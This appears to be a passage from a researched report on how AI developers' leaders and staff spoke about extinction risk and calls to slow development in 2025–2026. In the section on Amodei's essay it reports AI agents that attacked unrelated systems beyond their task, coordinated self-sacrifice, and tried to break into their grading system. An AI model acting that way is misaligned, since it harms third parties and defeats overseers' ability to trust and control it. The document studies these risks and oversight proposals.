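The new American government is the most obvious explanation for Altman's second testimony. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, and in February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Altman had stood beside Trump in January to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. OpenAI needed the government's help with land, power and permits, so it had good reason to adopt the government's language.

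The change of government better explains how forcefully Altman spoke in May 2025 than why his position had been shifting. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 five months before Trump took office, and Altman's optimistic interview was earlier still. Public figures could also still discuss extinction under Trump. Two months before chairing Altman's 2025 hearing, Senator Ted Cruz asked Musk, who was then working for Trump, how real the prospect was of killer robots annihilating humanity. Musk answered "20% likely, maybe 10%" within five to ten years.

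Competition and the need for investment fit the timing better. By 2024 OpenAI had several strong rivals and needed to raise tens of billions of dollars. A licensing system might have favoured OpenAI as the market leader in 2023, but now it could slow the company as it tried to keep its lead. Kwon cited competition with China in his letter about SB 1047, and Altman made the same argument in the Senate. These pressures gave Altman a reason to sound more optimistic, but they did not force him to. Anthropic faced the same rivals and also needed investors, yet Amodei kept publishing a figure that would alarm most of them.

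Anthropic did face criticism for being different. Sacks accused the company of both fear-mongering and pursuing regulatory capture. But a reputation for caution can help sell AI to businesses, so Amodei's candour may have done him less harm than the same candour would have done Altman.

Altman may also have changed his mind about part of the argument. In March 2025 OpenAI wrote that it used to think of AGI as a single sudden moment, but now saw it as one point in a series of gradually more useful systems. This view gives more reason to trust the gradual releases Altman had proposed in 2023, and is a reasonable argument against strict licences for early systems. It does not explain why requiring approval would be disastrous for the much stronger systems he had wanted to license in 2023. Most likely, he still thought extinction possible, had become more confident that gradual release would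 help, and had more to lose from regulation than before.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement that company leaders would find much harder to sign than the 2023 statement. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", lasting until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and controllably. Its preamble named "potential human extinction" among the reasons, along with economic obsolescence and loss of freedom.

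More than 800 people signed at first, and the total later passed 100,000. Signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Steve Wozniak, as well as Prince Harry, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk did not sign. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, was one of the few current employees of a frontier developer who did.

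Signing the 2023 statement had not required anyone to stop work, but signing this one would have meant calling for a ban on what several companies said they were trying to build. Altman had written in June that "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company". His absence therefore suggests that he was not prepared to call for a ban, but reveals little about how dangerous he thought superintelligence was. Mustafa Suleyman, by then head of Microsoft AI, came closer to the statement's position when he wrote in November that people must avoid "at all costs" systems that can endlessly improve and adopt their own purposes. Microsoft was then setting up a superintelligence team, which he said would keep people in control.

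A person could sincerely object to the statement because it does not specify who would decide whether scientists agreed, or how governments would enforce the ban in other countries. Scientists may also find it hard to agree on how to make superintelligence safe without building systems close to it, which is Anthropic's reason for training frontier models. Supporters could answer that a developer should have to produce evidence of safety first, as a drug company does, and that researchers can learn a lot from the systems they already have.

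### Chinese developers

No head of a leading Chinese AI company signed either statement. The Chinese signatories were mainly academics in both 2023 and 2025. In 2025 they included the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University.

Zhipu, a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University, came closest to acknowledging the risk when it joined the Seoul commitments. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, said in the UK government's announcement that developers of AGI had to align it with human values, "thereby safeguarding our future in an AI-driven world". He implied a danger but did not name it. DeepSeek, whose cheap and powerful model startled American investors in January 2025, was not among the 16 companies that joined. One of its researchers, Chen Deli, told a conference in November 2025 that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society, but the harm he described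 was mass unemployment.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2025 graded seven developers, partly on how openly they discuss extreme risks. Both Chinese companies, Zhipu and DeepSeek, received an F overall. The institute cautioned that its standards reward voluntary disclosure, which is less common among Chinese companies, and that China already regulates AI by law. A low grade for openness is therefore weak evidence of what the companies' leaders believe.

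Chinese officials have been more explicit than Chinese companies. In September 2024, a national standards committee published a safety framework that describes a future risk of AI acquiring resources, copying itself and "attempting to seize control from humans". In the United States, companies used the word extinction first and officials chose milder terms. Chinese executives have less freedom to alarm the public about a technology that the government wants to promote, and they don't need to persuade officials that loss of control is worth considering.

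## 2026: employees and chief executives call for a slower pace

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published a joint statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. By mid-September, 1,386 of them had signed it, including Dario Amodei and several of his co-founders at Anthropic, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman and Jan Leike had signed the 2023 extinction statement as OpenAI staff, and were at three other companies when they signed this one. Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 statement, but Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

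### Asking for the means to slow down

The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. Progress might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Companies, governments and the public might need more time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight, but each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

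The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that would make a deliberate slowdown possible, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Two companies might both prefer a slower race, but each would lose customers if it slowed down alone. A promise from one to slow down is of little use to the other unless somebody can check it, for example by inspecting data centres to find out what they are training. The request was smaller than the pause letter's call for an immediate halt, but more practical than the extinction statement.

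The joint text refers to losing control of AI but not to extinction. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had also signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Schulman thought the statement would help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate, and he wanted them to start designing the mechanisms for coordination before the government got involved. Sutskever warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

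That summer, AI agents from several companies broke into computer systems outside those companies. In early September, Fortune (2026) reported temporary changes in the pace of development. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called them a good first step but wanted slowdowns to be predictable, verifiable by outsiders, and applied to every frontier developer. Anthropic replied to such demands only in general terms. It noted that some of its senior leaders had signed the July statement and promised to say more in the coming weeks.

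### Coxon, Hubinger and Marks

Altman and other OpenAI leaders also warned in early September that AI was speeding into a frightening and uncontrollable phase, according to VandeHei and Allen. A few days later, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a very large body of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces his posts and several of the replies.

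Coxon said the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and were not saying so as a marketing stunt. He had heard executives and senior researchers express fear in private, and thought they toned it down for the press. Two people who still worked at Anthropic supported him that night. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the risk at more than 10 per cent within a decade. Samuel Marks leads its work on scalable oversight, which develops methods for supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. He wrote that the most senior employees were generally the most concerned.

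News reports treated these speakers as one group. VandeHei and Allen counted three Anthropic researchers, although Coxon wrote in his first post that he had already left. The speakers also made different predictions in their warnings, as did Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's nonprofit board the next day.

| Speaker | Position at the time | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
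| Coxon | Had just resigned from Anthropic | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | None given |
| Hubinger | Anthropic team leader | AI kills all humans | Next ten years | More than 10% |
| Marks | Anthropic team leader | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | Next few years | None given |
| Christiano, September | New member of OpenAI's nonprofit board | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | Very near term | "Meaningful" |
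| Christiano, November | Member of OpenAI's nonprofit board | AI takeover | Next year | About 10% |

Hubinger's statement was unusually clear for one by a developer's employee. He specified the outcome, the period and a minimum probability, whereas Amodei had given a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly". Spread evenly over ten years, Hubinger's minimum of 10 per cent is about 1 per cent a year. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. Hubinger's minimum was about 26 times as high and covered a much shorter period, though he had seen four more years of progress. He did not publish a calculation, so readers had to decide how far to trust his judgement.

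Mok complained that experts throughout the debate were expressing honest fears as subjective percentages over arbitrary periods, and that this mainly reinforced what people already believed.

Hubinger used "we" when he wrote that people at Anthropic really believed AI could kill all humans, and "I personally" when he gave the number. Neither sentence committed the company to a position. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". In its 2023 "Core Views", Anthropic had said it would assume that alignment might be impossible until it had enough evidence otherwise. The leader of its alignment science team now said publicly that the company was not clearly on track to solve alignment, while it continued to train stronger models.

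If the most senior people were the most worried, as Marks suggested, it is harder to argue that executives were using a fear they did not share. But Marks gave an impression, not survey results, and the pattern at Anthropic may have another explanation. People who feared AI founded the company and hired others who agreed with them, and many of those early employees are now senior. Senior staff may therefore be more worried because of who joined first, not because of what people learn from working on secret models.

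By the time Mok wrote on 17 September, X had counted 172 million views of Coxon's first post. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described an online panic among people who had just discovered that AI researchers routinely discussed the odds of human extinction. Many took Hubinger's reply for either a terrible public relations mistake or deliberate marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from going public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion. The marketing explanation is hard to reconcile with what he wrote. Investors might like to hear that a company's product is extremely powerful, but he had also told them that the company did not know how to make its future products safe.

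### Christiano joins OpenAI's board

Christiano had once led alignment research at OpenAI. On 9 September, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that he would join the nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how OpenAI manages risk. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level.

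His argument began with the fear that automating AI research would set off the loop of self-improvement that Good had described in 1965. OpenAI had predicted that it might have the necessary capabilities within 18 months. Christiano was very uncertain about the timing and thought it could easily take anywhere from several months to several years.

If developers built superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expected that "we will permanently lose control of it", and "then most people could die". He was warning about existential risk rather than forecasting extinction, and he joined the board because he thought OpenAI could help to prevent superintelligence from being built without that alignment. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and told outsiders to judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

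DeepMind's and Anthropic's founders had also argued that a worried person could do more good inside the industry. Christiano's case differs because he joined OpenAI's board to oversee the company, not to build its models, and was no less outspoken afterwards. In November, at the Hinton Lectures, he put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent. He said of the companies' work on algorithms, an important part of their research, "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

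### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) on his personal website. He listed the risks of AI as loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He had long thought that safety research and regulation could deal with these risks, but he now believed that developers also had to improve their models more slowly so that this work could keep up.

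His first reason was that progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. His second was that recursive self-improvement could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. He thought companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

Amodei's other reason was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. The agents also tried to break into the system that graded them. No one was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, an equally misaligned and more capable group could take over the entire internet with a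 botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

This argument is easier to examine than a probability of extinction on its own, because it starts from an event that investigators can study. It depends on the assumption that misalignment will not decrease as models become more capable. Amodei gave no proof of that, but developers who had failed to prevent the first attack would have little reason to be confident that misalignment would decrease. A botnet would still be far less harmful than human extinction, and Amodei wrote only that the damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

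His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

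The evaluators would check that a company followed its own safety rules, report incidents, and help to assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei suggested METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, as one possible supplier of evaluators. Such evaluators could have settled some of the earlier disputes. Outsiders could not check Altman's statement in 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, or how much computing power the Superalignment team had received.

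Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, doubted that this would be enough. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied in his newsletter that those supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties on the bank (*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). An evaluator invited by a company can report a broken promise but cannot fine anyone for it. Amodei wanted governments to require other companies to match Anthropic's commitment, which would partly meet the objection, but that part of the plan depended on a law that did not exist.

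The second step also needed the government, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing on how fast to develop their products. Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging".

He rejected the idea that developers should have slowed down earlier. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment, he said, would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. This is a reasonable answer for laboratory research, but the pause letter had also asked for time to write shared safety rules and set up outside auditing, which did not require stronger models. Three years later, the July statement, which Amodei signed, said the world still lacked the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

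### The limit set by China

Amodei wrote that researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. He also wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI. The two aims are hard to combine because, by his later estimate, the leading American companies' models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

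Suppose American companies would reach a dangerous level of capability in 24 months, and Chinese companies nine months after that. If only the American companies slow down, they can take at most nine extra months before the Chinese companies get there first. For them to take 18 extra months, the Chinese companies must be delayed by nine months too, either because China agrees to slow down or because export controls deprive them of chips. Amodei wanted the US government both to negotiate with China on safety and to keep the controls. China may be less willing to sign an agreement with a country that is trying to hold it back, though the controls could also give it something to bargain for.

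In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questioned how much the lead over China matters. Bauschard agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but thought that Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. A small advantage in models does not automatically bring military domination, which also depends on manufacturing, energy, allies and much else. Bauschard also asked why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to slow down because of loss of control, but not by much because of the lead. Winning a race to build an uncontrollable system gains the leader nothing, so the lead is valuable only if the leader uses it to make the system safe.

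### Agreement from rivals, and Trump's refusal

Three of Amodei's competitors answered the same day. Musk, whose AI company was by then part of SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman followed at 12.30 p.m. Eastern time, agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier". *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reports that he called the evaluators a great idea and promised that OpenAI would "do the same". Hassabis, who now chaired Google DeepMind, wrote in the evening that the details needed work but the direction was correct. He pointed to his company's recent proposal for an industry-wide standards body.

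Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023, though not the extinction statement two months later. An Axios timeline, which Mok reproduces, incorrectly describes him as having pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Mok thought the replies came so quickly that they almost seemed coordinated, and that they served competitive, financial and political interests as well as safety. Of the three, only Altman promised a specific action. He also told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

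Anthropic went ahead with its share sale. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published in Tech Policy Press, that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed slowing it down, and that the company had been telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. A common limit on speed tends to favor whichever company is ahead. Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but argued that nobody should rely on the industry to restrain itself. Amodei would probably have agreed with much of this, since he also warned that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom.

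In October 2025, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, had already accused Anthropic of fear-mongering and seeking regulatory capture. President Trump responded to the essay by saying that slowing down would give China an advantage, and blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the idea. On 14 September he called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Three days later, Grech (2026) observed in *Dario Is Right* that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the position they had just endorsed.

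Trump's point about China has some force against a slowdown by American companies alone. Leavy (2026) took his side for that reason in the UnHerd article *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The point has less force against Amodei's full plan, which included China in its third step and kept the export controls. Even an intelligent president would also need somebody inside the companies to tell him what their models were doing.

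### The White House accord

On 29 September, two weeks after he dismissed the idea, Trump signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with six companies. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) lists them as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies agreed to internal controls on their most advanced systems, independent audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the public needed to be confident that the technology worked as intended.

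None of these measures obliges a company to slow down, so Trump could sign the accord without accepting Amodei's main argument. The accord created no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) pointed out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, although the White House was considering giving it legal force. The companies had made similar voluntary promises to President Biden in 2023 and to the British and South Korean governments in 2024. But Amodei wrote that the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators, so his least disruptive proposal had gained some official support within three weeks. The White House also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which doesn't slow development but is a first step by the two governments toward treating the danger as shared.

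### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico published a confidential bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill Congress was already considering, The Next Web reported, and Anthropic said it would rewrite a passage on state laws that was "not precise enough". Six weeks later, Amodei outlined the legislation he wanted in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). On several points he asked for more than Anthropic's draft had.

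| Question | Draft bill, October | Amodei's essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Who would test models? | Evaluators, who would need no licence | Government agencies or organisations they license |
| When could the government block a model? | After showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk | When it posed an unacceptable risk to the public, under a defined administrative process |
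| What would happen to state laws? | The federal law would override some of them | States could go further in most areas |

The second row matters most for extinction risk. A government that has to wait until a catastrophe is imminent may act too late, particularly if the system conceals what it is doing. Anthropic had obtained a similar restriction in California's SB 1047 in 2024. Amodei now wanted the government to be able to stop training runs and a company's internal use of a model as well as public releases. He also opposed any weakening of companies' existing liability for harm. The criticism of the leaked bill may have pushed him towards these positions, but he had set them out in an essay, and Congress had passed neither the leaked bill nor his proposals.

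He also proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. A complete ban on using AI to develop AI would be hard to define, because companies had used it for years for routine tasks such as filtering data. A waiting period would give inspectors a date to check and researchers time to study a model before it influences its successor.

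### A delay of six weeks

The second essay also announced steps Anthropic was taking on its own. The company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company had also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to safety projects. As an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. It wanted other companies to follow, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar,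 2026).

Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also 12 to 23 per cent of a lead over China of six to 12 months. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) explained in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the effect was small because Anthropic had delayed one training run without stopping its research, and that the estimate was probably slightly too low.

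Both descriptions can be right. A pause may delay a company's next product by six weeks while its researchers keep finding better methods and its competitors carry on as before. The estimate comes from a model with very wide uncertainty, so the exact number of days means little, but it is still a useful warning against treating the length of a pause as the time society gains.

The 14-day wait received less attention, but the AI Futures Project thought it could matter more. In the group's model, if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. The delays accumulate because the wait applies to each new AI model. Five successive models would add up to 70 days of waiting, although older models could still help with research in the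 meantime. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended for the whole industry would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five months.

Lifland supported most of Amodei's legislative principles but thought he was too optimistic. Amodei had written that the right choices could make the risks "very small", but Lifland thought this would take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead over China allowed, and would therefore require an agreement with China. The group wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate the agreement. If China refused, the group thought American companies should resume research as slowly as they could without falling behind.

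Amodei rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits were great, and that it could be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Anthropic had made the same promise in 2023, again without specifying what evidence would change its mind. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Amodei asserted without argument that careful engineering would reduce the danger to an acceptable level. Hubinger admitted in September that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, which gives that complaint some weight.

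Six days before the essay appeared, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal did not make it safe. The employees spoke anonymously and outsiders could not examine the models they described, which is an argument for evaluators with access to unreleased systems. According to Amodei, such evaluators had begun work at Anthropic by the end of November.

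### Who spoke, and what it cost them, compared with 2023

Campaigners outside the industry organised the pause letter and the extinction statement in 2023, but in 2026 people inside the companies made the case for slowing down. The 1,386 signatures from developers' staff were a large increase from 2023, when more than 30 people at Google DeepMind and at least 15 at OpenAI signed the extinction statement in its first two days. The companies had also grown since then.

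The joint statements became more specific about policy but named a less extreme harm. The 2023 statement used the word "extinction" and proposed no policy. The July statement described a specific way people might lose control, through the automation of AI research, and asked a particular government to act on it. It did not use the word "extinction", though individual researchers did. Hubinger, a researcher, gave a probability of extinction without proposing a policy, while Amodei, a chief executive, proposed a policy without giving such a probability.

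Company leaders who signed in 2023 gave up almost nothing. In 2026 Coxon gave up his job, and OpenAI postponed a share sale that might have raised a great deal of money, although a company can have several reasons to wait. Anthropic gave up at least six weeks and the work of more than 100 people on its next models. It announced the delay 11 days after its stock market debut, which raised $81 billion in the largest share sale on record, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The pause letter had asked every developer for a pause that outsiders could verify and that lasted at least six months, about four times as long as Anthropic's. Anthropic's delay was voluntary and affected one company, but no frontier developer had been willing to make such a sacrifice when the letter came out.
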